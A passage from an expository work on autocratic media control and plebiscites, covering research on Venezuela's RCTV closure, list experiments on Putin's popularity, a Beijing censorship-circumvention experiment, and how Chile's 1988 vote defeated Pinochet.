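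That left one opposition channel, the news station Globovisión, which people without cable could receive only around Caracas and Valencia. Knight and Tribin (2019), in *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, used ratings to find out what RCTV's audience watched instead. Very few stayed to watch the news on TVes. Within range of Globovisión, the average household without cable lost 153 minutes a week of RCTV news and watched 78 more minutes of Globovisión, replacing about half of the loss. Elsewhere, the average household without cable lost 102 minutes and had no opposition channel to turn to.

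Knight and Tribin then compared Chávez's results in 2004 and 2006 with those in 2007, 2009 and 2012. His share of the vote fell by about 5 points in municipalities without Globovisión and by about 7 in those with it, so the surviving channel reduced his share by about 2 points. Their figures imply that each extra minute of opposition news a week reduced it by 0.07 points. By that measure, three extra minutes moved opinion more than the same amount of the American channel MSNBC but less than that of Fox News.

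Knight and Tribin also estimated what would have happened if Chávez had closed both channels. In Globovisión's areas, his vote would have risen by 11 points relative to the rest of the country, instead of falling by about 2. None of the other studies comes as close to measuring what a ruler gains by silencing all critical television, but the figure is speculative because it extends the observed effect of a 27-minute difference in weekly viewing in a straight line to 159 minutes.

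Even the 2-point estimate depends on few places. Globovisión's signal covered most of the area in only 16 of Venezuela's 335 municipalities, and these clustered around two big cities. If city dwellers turned against Chávez for some other reason in 2007, the result would look the same. Knight and Tribin still found the effect when they compared these municipalities only with others in the same part of the country, and internet use had not grown significantly faster in the covered municipalities. But two of the three later votes were referendums on changing the constitution, and Chávez lost the first. Some of his supporters may have opposed the changes, and they may have been more common in the cities.

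The gap between the two groups of municipalities shrank after 2009. Knight and Tribin suggest that viewers elsewhere learned to take censorship into account. In their model, journalists sometimes have nothing to report and the government sometimes suppresses bad news, so viewers who hear nothing must guess why. Suppose the government is doing badly half the time, journalists find out the truth half the time, and a censoring government blocks every bad report. The table shows what viewers under such a government conclude.

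| How likely viewers think it is that the government censors | Belief that it is doing badly, after hearing nothing | Average belief, counting the good reports too |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 45% |
| 100% | 67% | 50% |

Only viewers who know about the censorship are right on average. If Venezuelans moved down this table over several years, the government's advantage would have faded, as Knight and Tribin found it did. It would not necessarily have disappeared, because a ruler can affect what people decide even when their average belief is correct, as in the example of state media that lie two thirds of the time.

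The spread of cable offers a simpler explanation. The share of households with cable rose from 17 percent in 2004 to 40 percent in 2011, and cable carried Globovisión everywhere. People outside the range of Globovisión's transmitters were regaining access to opposition news, so the difference between them and people within range would have shrunk even if nobody had learned to discount anything.

### Votes lost over soap operas

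*Collateral Censorship* (Kronick and Marshall, 2024) compared voters with and without cable. RCTV returned on cable within months, so only people with a television but no cable, who made up 60 percent or more of the population, lost it for good. Over the next four elections, these voters moved away from Chávez by three to four points relative to voters who could still watch RCTV. If the loss of critical news had been all that mattered, they should have moved towards him.

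Kronick and Marshall conclude that voters punished Chávez for taking away programmes they enjoyed. He lost votes mainly where people had been most likely to watch RCTV. In surveys, people in municipalities where more viewers lost the channel became more negative about Chávez, but not about the economy or the state of democracy. Voters also punished him less where they could not watch Globovisión instead. This agrees with Knight and Tribin's result, since the friendlier news on the remaining channels seems to have won back some of the votes that the closure lost.

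Households with cable were probably richer than those without, and their politics could have diverged for other reasons. But the two groups' votes had moved in parallel before 2007, and the result held when Kronick and Marshall allowed richer and poorer areas to follow different trends.

The closure seems to have changed what everyone watched, an effect that comparisons between neighbours cannot measure. Kronick and Marshall used large language models to classify about 4,000 hours of newscasts from 2006 to 2009. After RCTV closed, its main competitors, Venevisión and Televen, became friendlier to the government relative to Globovisión. They also spent less time on crime and domestic policy and more on international news. Viewers with and without cable saw the same friendlier coverage, so Chávez may have gained from the closure overall, even though the people who lost RCTV punished him.

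Kronick and Marshall attribute the friendlier coverage to weaker competition, because viewers who disliked a slanted newscast now had fewer alternatives. They found no comparable change in newspapers and take this as evidence against a general climate of fear. But newspapers do not need broadcasting licences, so the same pattern would appear if station owners feared losing theirs. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported that dozens of other radio and television stations were also waiting for renewals, and that some had cut back critical programmes. Human Rights Watch found the government's critics still as vocal as its supporters, but warned of powerful incentives for self-censorship.

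The difference matters to a ruler deciding whether to close a channel. If competition explains the change, he has to remove a major rival to make the other channels friendlier. If fear explains it, he may be able to get the same result more easily by threatening one station while letting it keep showing soap operas.

### Censorship that people notice

The closure of RCTV was obvious to Venezuelans. It provoked large protests, and 70 percent of people disapproved of it. Censorship has also backfired on governments when it interrupted a habit or when people could check it against another source.

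In September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland, where it had been freely available. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied how users responded. Millions of people obtained virtual private networks to get round the block, and the same software gave them access to websites that China had censored for years. Many of these new users joined Twitter and Facebook. Although they had shown little interest in politics, they began to follow Chinese activists, read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and discuss the protests in Hong Kong.

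Hobbs and Roberts measured what people read and wrote, so their study does not show whether the block weakened the government. Users who did not use software to get around the block lost access to Instagram. The backlash also depended on the block being sudden. People do not seek out a service they have never used, so a government that blocks one before it becomes popular should face much less backlash.

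In East Germany, many viewers could compare state news with West German television. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2020), by Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula, combines weekly surveys of how East Germans rated state television in 1989 with daily records of West German news. Thousands of people were leaving for the West that year, and East German news concealed or distorted the exodus. Viewers who could detect this from conflicting Western reports turned against the state's coverage. The surveys measured opinions of state television, not of the government, but this shift came in the weeks before the revolution that ended the regime.

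Foreign television sometimes helped the East German government. As Kronick and Marshall note, Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in 2009 that access to West German television made East Germans more satisfied with life under the regime. They concluded that this was because its entertainment made life more bearable. The two findings are compatible, because the same channels could entertain people for years and then expose a lie in a crisis. Together with the votes Chávez lost over RCTV, they suggest that a ruler who wants people to stay content should not take away their entertainment, even when he distrusts the broadcaster.

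### Bad news and someone to blame

A ruler can avoid many of these drawbacks by letting the media report bad news and controlling only the explanation. Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal documented this in *How Autocrats Manipulate Economic News* (2019), which analysed daily economic reports from Russia's largest state television network. The network reported bad economic news but blamed it on outside forces, and it credited good news to Russian politicians. It did this more around elections and protests. Huang and Chen call the technique selective attribution.

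The technique suits economic news because people can check reports about the economy against their own wages and shop prices, but cannot easily check what caused a recession. If broadcasters announced a boom during a recession, viewers would mainly learn that broadcasters lie.

Suppose people think a ruler is 50 percent likely to be competent. A competent ruler has a bad year 40 percent of the time and an incompetent one 80 percent of the time. After a bad year, people should lower their estimate to 33 percent. Television can keep their estimate at 50 percent, without falsifying any statistics, by convincing them that a world crisis would have ruined the year under any ruler.

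Some of the explanations are true. The price of oil fell by more than half between 2014 and early 2016, and no Russian government could have prevented the damage. A viewer who checked a report blaming oil prices would have found it accurate. The bias shows only across many reports, because an honest broadcaster would sometimes blame politicians for bad years and credit high oil prices for good ones. Few viewers compare that many reports, so selective attribution is much harder to notice than a blocked website or a missing channel.

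Rozenas and Stukal studied what the network broadcast, so their evidence cannot show how many viewers accepted its excuses. The natural experiments do not show this either, because each measures the effect of a whole channel, including its choice of stories, tone, entertainment and excuses. To isolate the effect of the excuses, researchers would need to find people who heard the same bad news without them, or run an experiment in which they wrote the news reports themselves.

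## Experiments with citizens: censorship, true opinion and expected victory

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who sees a message or gets past a censor, so they don't need a natural barrier, such as a line of hills, to separate the groups they compare. But most such studies still end with survey questions, and people who live under an autocrat may not answer honestly. In January 2015, 86 percent of Russians told interviewers from the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they approved of Vladimir Putin. That could mean that few Russians wanted to remove him, or that many were hiding their opinion and he depended on fear more than the polls suggested.

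### Counting supporters without identifying them

A list experiment lets researchers estimate how many people hold an opinion without asking anyone to state it. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a list of three politicians, and the other sees the same list with a fourth name added. Each person says how many of the politicians he supports, but not which. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so if people in the first group support 1.1 politicians on average and those in the second support 1.8, about 70% of respondents support the fourth politician.

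Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in early 2015 (*Is Putin's popularity real?*, 2017). In January, Russians shown a list of three party leaders supported 1.11 of them on average, and those shown the same list plus Putin supported 1.92, which implies that 81 percent supported Putin. A second list, of Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin, gave 79 percent. Chance could explain the gap between either figure and 86 percent, and the researchers concluded that most of his support was sincere. The method does not measure how strong that support was. PONARS Eurasia's *Why we should be confident that Putin is genuinely popular in Russia* points out that the 80 percent could have been devoted followers or people who would desert him at the first setback.

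The same researchers repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022, and the gap grew. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues do not take the new gap at face value because of their results for names that Russians have no obvious reason to lie about, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. The table gives a range where they used more than one list.

| Survey | Name added to the list | Support when asked directly | Support according to the lists |
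|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 55–63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 23–40% |

Support for Castro fell about as much as support for Putin when Russians were asked through lists instead of directly. The likely reason is artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. If the gap were due to fear, Russians must also have been pretending to like Castro and Brezhnev, and we would expect the lists to reveal more hidden support for Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government had just arrested. They revealed hardly any. About 20 percent of Russians said openly in early 2021 that they supported Navalny, and the lists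 gave between 15 and 23 percent. If the lists deflated his support too, he was more popular than the polls showed.

Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but their evidence does not rule out that a fair number of people were pretending to support him. If the gap between direct answers and list estimates for Castro measures how much the lists understate support, subtracting it from Putin's gap in June 2022 leaves seven points with lists of politicians and nothing with lists of everyday statements. The margin of error on each of these differences is more than ten points, so one Russian in ten could have been lying without the experiment detecting it. The lists may also understate support for some politicians more than others, which would make the subtraction meaningless.

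The method is better at measuring change. Between June 2021 and June 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support rose by 15 points when interviewers asked directly and by about as much in the list experiments. If the lists understated support by the same amount both times, the wartime rise was real.

List experiments cannot measure the opinions of people who refuse to be interviewed. Only 43 percent of those approached in June 2022 agreed to take part. If 84 percent of those who took part supported Putin but only 60 percent of those who refused did, his true support was 70 percent.

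Support for the war is similarly uncertain. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid support or secret dissent?*, surveyed 3,000 Russians online and found that 71 percent supported the war when asked directly, compared with 61 percent in a list experiment. They read the difference as people hiding their views. But list experiments have also understated support for several harmless names by at least ten points, although this error may work differently online.

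Polls still show that a large majority approves of Putin. The state pollster VTsIOM put his approval at 72.3 percent in mid-November 2026, according to Ведомости's *ВЦИОМ отметил рост доверия к Путину* (2026). By Treisman's account, Russia had been a fear dictatorship for several years by then, so this figure is harder to interpret than the one from 2015. The Russia Program (2025) found 77 percent approval in September 2024 and that people support Putin even when they disagree with what he does. It doubts that such approval amounts to loyalty.

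### Free access that few students used

If people sincerely approve of a ruler because censors hide his failures, they might change their minds once they can read freely. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this on about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already used software to get round China's censorship. They gave two thirds of the rest, chosen at random, 18 months' free use of a fast and reliable program of this kind that normally cost $25 a month.

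Only 55 percent of the students offered the tool activated it. When the researchers gave other students a free subscription to a Chinese video service, 86 percent activated it within a week. Students who had the tool spent almost no time on blocked news sites, and fewer than 5 percent of its active users visited such sites regularly. Fear does not seem to have been the main reason, since most of the men and women in the study used the tool to look at pornography. More than 99 percent of the students knew about censorship.

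Chen and Yang also encouraged a random subset of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing blocked websites, which had little effect. Over the next two months they ran four quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students began to read the site and kept reading after the payments stopped. Among active users of the tool, encouraged students spent nearly seven minutes a week more on it than the others, about half as long as a paying American subscriber spent on the newspaper's website. At the end, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to keep their access, compared with fewer than 1 percent of students who had never had the tool and bought it.

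Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news. People who expect to learn nothing from a source do not read it, so they never discover they were wrong. The quizzes gave students another reason to read foreign news. Habit could also explain why they kept reading, and the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations.

Reading uncensored news changed the students' opinions considerably. They rated their trust in the central government 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale than students who had not read it, and they expected China's economy to grow almost a percentage point more slowly. Their forecast for the Shanghai stock market turned out too low, so they were not always closer to the truth. The median persuasion rate across outcomes was 45 percent, far higher than most studies of media in democracies have found. They were no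 more likely to report taking part in protests, but more of them planned to apply to graduate schools abroad. About 21 percent of the other students intended to do so, and encouragement and access together raised this share by 13.5 percentage points.

Censored news spread slowly from students who had access to it to their friends. When one student learned of a censored story, a roommate without access had, on average, about a 12 percent chance of learning it from her. News of the Panama Papers, leaked files on offshore wealth, spread much further. Among students with an informed roommate, 78 percent could answer a question about them, compared with 56 percent of those without one.

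Chen and Yang used these rates to simulate giving every student free access. The share who knew about the Panama Papers would rise by only three percentage points. If every student also received the encouragement, the share would reach 98 percent, with roommates responsible for about half the increase. It would stay above 90 percent even if students then had to pay for access. The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, but it probably would if a whole university began reading the *New York Times*.

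Censorship can therefore rest on low demand for information as well as on blocked supply. A government can leave holes in its firewall for businesses and determined readers as long as most people don't want to use them. Similarly, people with a nominal right to correct their ruler may not investigate that ruler, even when free to do so, if they expect to find nothing. Their expectation then goes untested. The students excluded from the experiment are an exception, since more than a fifth of those at the more selective university had independently obtained software to bypass the firewall.

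People respond more readily to critical material when they don't have to search for it. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people in China short videos about a proposed Public Security Law and then gave them a chance to send the government their views. Without a video, about 11 percent were willing to object. Critical videos raised this by 6.6 percentage points and nationalist ones lowered it by 4.8. The nationalist videos dissuaded about four in ten of those who would have objected, while the critical ones persuaded about 7 percent of those who would not have. People on social media can come across political criticism while looking for something else, which may help explain why mobile internet lowered approval of governments elsewhere even though free access had so little effect in Beijing.

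### Popularity that feeds on itself

A ruler's popularity may also depend on how popular people think he is. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2023) tested this in four Russian surveys between November 2020 and September 2021. Putin's approval was then a little over 60 percent, a clear majority but far below the 80 percent or more he had after annexing Crimea. The researchers could therefore describe the same rating as high or low without lying. Some respondents read that a strong and stable majority supported him, others read that his rating was lower than in recent years, and a third group read neither.

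The unfavourable description lowered support for Putin by 6 to 11 points. In the largest survey, support fell from 56 to 45 percent. People might only have felt freer to admit what they already thought, so the researchers added a list experiment to that survey. It showed a fall of 12 points, which suggests that many respondents changed their minds. Artificial deflation is less of a problem here, because it should affect readers of both descriptions equally and so cancel out. However, the list estimate has a margin of error of about eight points, so some of the change could still have come from people answering more candidly.

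The favourable description of Putin's popularity had no measurable effect overall. Buckley and colleagues suggest that it told people nothing new, but their evidence for this is weak, since only about 42 percent of Russians in late 2021 believed that most citizens supported the president. They also suggest that people pay more attention to bad news. Under either explanation, a ruler in Putin's position seems to gain more from hiding a decline in support than from publicising majority support.

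The experiment does not show why people followed the crowd. They may like to agree with those around them, or assume that others know something they don't. The unfavourable description also mentioned a decline, and people could reasonably take falling approval as a sign that the president was governing worse.

Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people hide what they really want, such as a change of government. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argues that whether people show their dislike of a government depends on how large the opposition appears, so a small rise in its apparent size can bring down a government that seemed unshakeable.

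Suppose ten people all want the ruler gone, but most will say so only after enough others have. The first will speak alone. The second and third each wait for two others, the fourth waits for three, the fifth for four, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first speaks, and the ruler appears to have 90 percent support. If the second becomes slightly braver and waits for only one other, he speaks too. The third then speaks because two others have, and the rest follow in turn until all ten have spoken. Nobody's opinion of the ruler has changed, and a pollster who asked direct questions the day before would have seen no danger.

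Kuran (1991) uses this theory in *Now out of Never* to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised even the people who took part in them. People had hidden their dislike of their governments, and so had misled one another about how likely an uprising was to succeed.

In Buckley and colleagues' account, by contrast, people's private opinions change too. Their support is sincere while it lasts, so even a perfectly confidential poll would show that the ruler is popular, yet he could still fall quickly. Suppose bad news directly lowers his support by 4 points, and each point people see him lose makes him lose another half point. He then loses 4 + 2 + 1 and so on, for a total of 8 points. If each visible point made him lose another nine tenths of a point, he would lose 40. The Russian surveys don't show how large this fraction is, and it may change as support falls.

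A staged landslide can therefore help a ruler by sustaining sincere support among people who follow the majority, as well as by keeping hidden opponents from finding one another.

### News that viewers already agree with

In *Rethinking Propaganda*, Anton Shirikov (2022) argues that state media mainly strengthen the loyalty of existing supporters by telling them things that fit their beliefs and identity, which he calls affirmation. He thinks researchers have paid too much attention to how autocrats persuade sceptics. In two randomised experiments in Russia, government supporters trusted reports from state media more than reports from independent media. Columbia Journalism Review's *How does propaganda work?* gives the example of pride in the Soviet victory in the Second World War, which Russian authorities have used to make current news stories believable.

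Blum (2023), in *Preferring Propaganda*, tested whether viewers trust state channels only out of loyalty to a familiar brand. In what she calls a "blind taste test", Russians chose between news items without knowing their sources. Regular viewers of state news still preferred the items from state media. The test cannot show how they acquired this preference, which years of watching state television may have created.

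This kind of trust can be rational. Chen and Yang cite a 2006 model by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro in which rational readers who cannot check a report directly trust an outlet more if it agrees with what they already believe. A ruler who starts with a sympathetic majority can then keep its trust by agreeing with it. In *Propaganda That Sells*, Shirikov concludes that such a ruler can ignore informed sceptics, because independent media mostly appeal to people who are already critical. This makes the informed elite less dangerous than in Guriev and Treisman's model, where a single honest message can bring down the ruler.

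Propaganda that affirms what most people already believe stops working if the majority turns against the regime. Early in the war, Shirikov wrote in *Russians live in a propaganda bubble* that state media would lose its power if support for the regime crumbled. Russian television's divided effect on Ukrainian voters fits this.

In the Beijing experiment, by contrast, uncensored news had larger effects on students who had begun with a more favourable view of the government, whereas affirmation theory implies that they should have trusted such news least. This may be partly because students who were already very critical had little room to become more so. Time could also matter, since Shirikov's respondents judged individual reports, while the students could read a newspaper for over a year and decide whether it was reliable. China's critics may also have seemed less hostile to the students'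 identity than Russian independent media seem to that of government supporters. No single experiment has varied all three factors, so it remains uncertain whether loyal supporters of a ruler can learn to trust his critics.

### Slogans that annoy and deter

Propaganda can also work on people who dislike it. In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Haifeng Huang used a survey experiment with real messages from a Chinese campaign to test his theory that crude propaganda signals strength. As the theory predicts, the messages worsened people's opinion of the regime and reduced their willingness to protest.

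Crude propaganda works badly for a ruler who must win elections. People it discourages from protesting can still vote against him in secret, and its slogans give them more reason to. It therefore suits a ruler who faces no real vote better than it suits a spin dictator, unless voters also conclude that the spin dictator will ignore the result.

Heavy-handed propaganda deters protest less in a crisis. *Twisted tongue*, a 2025 study, reports a survey experiment from December 2022, when China was abruptly abandoning its strict COVID controls. It found that heavy-handed slogans in favour of reopening deterred protest less because they reinforced people's belief that protest was righteous. Softer messages contradicted the government's earlier arguments, and people who read them thought less of its handling of the epidemic.

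Hidden methods don't irritate people the way slogans do, but exposure can undermine them. In *Knowing is disturbing*, a 2025 study, researchers told people in China about digital censorship and surveillance that the government largely conceals. Participants' positive emotions fell sharply, while their negative emotions rose only slightly. General awareness of censorship may not be enough to have this effect, since nearly all the Beijing students knew about it and most did nothing.

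### Minutes of treatment, decades of exposure

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and their participants, including the control groups, had already lived with official media for years. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more message, which could be almost nothing even if earlier messages had shaped everything the participants believed. A large effect in a survey may also vanish by the following week, once people return to their usual news.

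Davide Cantoni and colleagues studied longer exposure by comparing students who had studied under China's old high-school curriculum with those who had studied under a new one, introduced between 2004 and 2010. According to Huang and Chen, those taught the new curriculum thought better of how China is governed and were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy. They had also learned more facts about Chinese political institutions, which may account for part of the change. But even this study covers only a few years of lessons, and it cannot show how people would think if they had never heard the official view, because every student had grown up with it.

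Of these experiments, the Beijing one comes closest to removing controlled information instead of adding more. Its participants were students who had volunteered for paid surveys, and 24 percent of them dropped out before the end, at roughly similar rates across groups. Older people might change less after a lifetime of official news, or more if they had known less to begin with. The students also changed their views while nearly everyone around them still read the usual news. If a whole country changed its sources at once, people would see others changing their minds too. Judging by Buckley and colleagues' evidence, that could move opinion further than any experiment on separate individuals would predict.

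## Votes that rulers lost, and votes they overrode

A national vote can show everyone at once how many others have turned against their ruler. A ruler who fears this can call a plebiscite instead of an open election, because a plebiscite gives him more control over the result.

### Five ways to control a plebiscite

A ruler can control a plebiscite by deciding whether to call it, how to word it, when to hold it, what happens after a "no" and how the votes are counted. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, controlled all five. French voters had elected him president in 1848, but the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term. On 2 December 1851 he used the army to dissolve the National Assembly. Less than three weeks later he asked Frenchmen to keep him in power and let him write a new constitution.

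The authorities printed only "yes" ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote "no" had to bring his own. Louis-Napoleon had promised to hand his mandate to a new assembly if he lost. But he had already dissolved the old one and arrested its leading members, so nobody could tell who would govern after a "no". The official count was 92 percent "yes". In November 1852 he asked voters whether to restore the Empire with himself as emperor, and the official count was 97 percent "yes".

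Napoleon III held his last plebiscite in May 1870. It asked voters to approve the liberal reforms he had made since 1860, so a liberal who wanted the reforms but not the emperor had no way to say so. Eighty-three percent voted in favour. Within four months the Prussians had captured him in battle and France was a republic.

Later rulers refined the wording. Pinochet's 1978 ballot asked Chileans to support him in defending the country's dignity against "international aggression", and printed the national flag beside "yes" and a black rectangle beside "no". In 2020 Russians had one vote on some 200 constitutional amendments, which combined pension protections with a clause allowing Putin two more terms. Azerbaijan's rulers instead asked 29 separate questions on a single day in both 2009 and 2016.

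How a referendum counts people who don't vote can matter more than how the question is worded. In 1801 the government of the Batavian Republic, the Dutch state under French influence, counted everyone who did not vote as a "yes" and announced 87 percent approval. In 1987 Poland's communist government required its reforms to win the support of more than half of all eligible voters, so not voting had the same effect as voting "no". About two thirds of those who voted backed the reforms, but a third of the electorate stayed at home, and the proposals failed with the support of roughly 45 percent of eligible voters.

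If everything else fails, officials can change the count. In 1800 Napoleon's brother Lucien, the interior minister, reported three million votes for a new constitution. The historian Claude Langlois showed in 1972 that only about half of them were real.

### How often rulers win

Dictators who call a plebiscite "almost never lose", according to Penadés and Velasco, who give no figure. In *Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites*, Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe (2018) analysed 162 referendums held in autocratic and unfree states between 1800 and 2012. The political scientist Robin Gut names four that such governments lost: Uruguay in 1980, Poland in 1987, Chile in 1988 and Zimbabwe in 2000. If those were the only defeats among the 162, rulers won about 98 percent of the time. Gut was giving examples, so the real rate is probably a little lower.

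Governments of all kinds do well when they ask voters to approve a whole constitution. Elkins and Hudson, in *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*, found that voters approved 94 percent of 179 new constitutions put to them between 1789 and 2016. They approved only 61 percent of 451 amendments, but many of the rejections came from democracies such as Australia. Results are uncertain mainly in democracies, and they also vary by region. Brookings' *Populist and authoritarian referendums* (2019) describes how referendums helped several African presidents extend their powers or escape term limits after 2010, while most populist referendums in Europe failed.

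Plebiscites also seem to help dictatorships last. In Penadés and Velasco's data for 1946 to 2008, 41 percent of authoritarian regimes held at least one referendum. Those that did were about 27 percent less likely to fall at any given time, after allowing for wealth, growth, natural resources and type of regime. Presidential elections were associated with shorter survival, perhaps because even a controlled election gives opponents a candidate to organise around.

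The estimate probably exaggerates the benefit. It counts a regime as a plebiscite user if it ever held one, and a regime that collapses in its second year has had little time to do so. Even if plebiscites had no effect, many short-lived regimes would be counted as non-users. Dictators tend to hold plebiscites early, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

Penadés and Velasco's other tests avoid the problem by counting the years since the last plebiscite. The risk of a coup dropped in the first few years, stayed low for about ten and then returned to normal. Large protests also became less likely for a while, but this result was weaker and depended more on which other votes the model took into account. The pattern fits the idea that a landslide doesn't change opponents' minds but leaves them unsure how many others agree with them, and that over time they can work out who else voted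 "yes" without meaning it. Rulers choose when to hold these votes, so they may also pick moments when they are already safe.

### Chile, 1988

Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile mainly by fear. His forces killed or "disappeared" more than 3,000 people after the coup of 1973, and truth commissions later recognised over 38,000 victims of political imprisonment and torture. In 1980 he put a new constitution to a vote with no electoral register, and in some places more people voted than were eligible. The constitution gave him eight more years in power, then required a yes-or-no vote on whether a candidate chosen by the military commanders would rule for the next eight.

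Pinochet had therefore given up control of the date. He could still have avoided the vote, for instance by making way for another candidate. The heads of the navy, air force and police would have preferred a civilian, but Pinochet insisted on standing because he expected to win.

The opposition had years to prepare. Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, an edited collection of declassified American records, describes a registration drive that began long before the campaign and had to overcome both fear and the suspicion that the regime would cheat. About 7.4 million people registered. Matilde Mercado Girard, who at 16 was too young to vote, handed out leaflets urging others to sign up. She explains in Swissinfo's *What Chile’s 1988 referendum can teach democrats today* that more real voters meant Pinochet could manipulate a smaller share of the total.

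The final figures support her claim. "No" won by 848,000 votes, and only 177,000 registered voters stayed at home. Even if officials had cast a "yes" ballot for each of them, they would have closed only about a fifth of the gap. To reverse the result, they would have had to alter votes that people had cast.

For a month before the vote, each side had fifteen minutes of free television a night, at 11 pm. These slots became the most watched programme in the country. The government also advertised in prime time, and most news coverage favoured it. The No campaign mixed testimony from torture victims with a cheerful jingle promising that joy was coming. Pinochet's interior minister, Sergio Fernández, later admitted that the No broadcasts were better argued and better filmed, and had better music.

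González and Prem (2018) found in *Can television bring down a dictator?* that exposure to television increased the opposition's vote, and that the effect was large compared with similar estimates from democracies. *Voting for Democracy* used a post-vote survey to compare similar Chileans who had and had not seen the advertisements, and also found that the No campaign's broadcasts won votes. Neither result shows that television decided the outcome. "No" won 56 percent of the valid votes, so the broadcasts were decisive only if they moved about 6 percent of voters from "yes" to "no".

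Some viewers may have learned something new about Pinochet, while others already opposed him and learned that it was safe to say so. Mercado Girard remembers people at her school finding out, around 1988, whom they could trust with stories about relatives in prison or exile. By 29 September, the American embassy was reporting that the public increasingly saw "No" as the winning side.

### The night of the count

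Pinochet did not intend to leave if he lost. According to American intelligence, his supporters planned to stage violence, declare a state of emergency and suspend the vote. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, reports that a Chilean general, Jorge Zincke, indirectly passed word of the plan to an election-monitoring group, which told the American embassy. Ronald Reagan's government, which had lost patience with Pinochet, warned him, his ministers and his generals not to cancel the vote.

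On the evening of 5 October the government announced that "yes" was ahead and then stopped releasing results. State television switched to a cartoon. The plan, according to a CIA informant, was to call Pinochet's supporters into the streets to celebrate, provoke clashes and bring in the army to restore order. It failed because the police refused an order to lift the cordon keeping crowds out of central Santiago.

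Meanwhile the opposition ran its own count. Volunteers collected the result from each polling station and passed it by phone or on foot to a central office, which added up the figures. The method works because officials find it much easier to invent a national total than to change thousands of local results that witnesses have already written down.

The other members of the ruling junta also followed the opposition's figures, because the government had cut them off from the official results, according to a US military intelligence report, DIA's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*. When Fernando Matthei, head of the air force, arrived at the presidential palace at about one in the morning, he told reporters that "No" seemed to have won, in order to limit what Pinochet could do next.

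Inside, Pinochet demanded extraordinary powers and produced a document for the others to sign. He talked of having the armed forces seize the capital. Fernández argued that 43 percent was a victory. Matthei refused twice, telling Pinochet he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. The others refused too. At about 2 am the government published the true result.

The report carries a warning that it is not fully evaluated intelligence, and accounts differ over which of the other commanders spoke up. The accounts agree that Pinochet tried to overturn the vote and that men who controlled armed forces stopped him. Those men had something to gain from a legal transfer of power. Under the constitution they had helped to write, a "no" vote left Pinochet in office until March 1990, and he then remained head of the army until 1998, so they could accept defeat without immediately handing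 the country to their enemies.

### Other votes that rulers lost

Gut's list leaves out Venezuela's 2007 vote, which Hugo Chávez narrowly lost a few months after closing the country's most popular television channel.

| Vote | What the government wanted | Voted "no" | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay, 1980 | A constitution preserving the military's power | 57% | A civilian president took office in 1985 |
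| Chile, 1988 | Eight more years for Pinochet | 56% | An elected president took office in 1990 |
| Zimbabwe, 2000 | A constitution allowing Robert Mugabe two more terms | 55% | Mugabe ruled until 2017 |
| Venezuela, 2007 | Wide constitutional changes, including no limit on presidential terms | 51% | A second vote ended term limits in 2009 |

Uruguay's military dominated the mass media and tightly restricted its opponents. Handelman explains in *Politics and Plebiscites* that it still could not persuade voters that its constitution would bring more than cosmetic change. Parties that had been dormant for years opposed it almost unanimously. According to *Uruguay 1980-1981*, voters' rejection of the constitution helped bring more political change in a few months than the country had seen in the previous seven years. The Chilean opposition later sent a delegate to learn how Uruguayans had defeated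 it.

In all four countries the opposition campaigned for "no" instead of boycotting the vote. People who disagreed about almost everything else could unite behind "no", whereas an election would have forced them to agree on a candidate. Each ruler also expected to win, or he would not have called the vote (or, in Pinochet's case, stood in it).

The defeats were also alike in that none removed the ruler at once, which may explain why the governments accepted them. Mugabe and Chávez each lost a vote on a proposal but stayed in office, and Uruguay's generals held power for more than four years after their defeat. A government with so little to lose immediately may decide it is better off accepting a "no" than falsifying the count.

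A ruler who accepts a "no" can often still get what he wanted. Uruguay's regime carried out some of the rejected changes anyway, as Elkins and Hudson note. Two months after his defeat, Mugabe had parliament pass a clause from the rejected draft that let the government seize farmland without paying for the land. Chávez asked voters again. If a ruler has a 40 percent chance of winning each vote and can hold three, he has a 78 percent chance of winning at least one, and he may need only one "yes" to end term limits.

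### Results that rulers got round

Evo Morales of Bolivia used a court to get around a referendum he had lost. In February 2016, 51 percent of voters refused to let him stand for a fourth term. In November 2017 the constitutional court ruled that term limits violated politicians' human rights, and he stood in 2019. On election night officials stopped updating the quick count, a preliminary tally with no legal force, while he was short of the lead he needed to avoid a second round. When they resumed almost a day later, he had that lead. Analysts still argue about whether there was fraud. Many Bolivians protested, and after three weeks the police mutinied, the army chief suggested that Morales resign, and he did.

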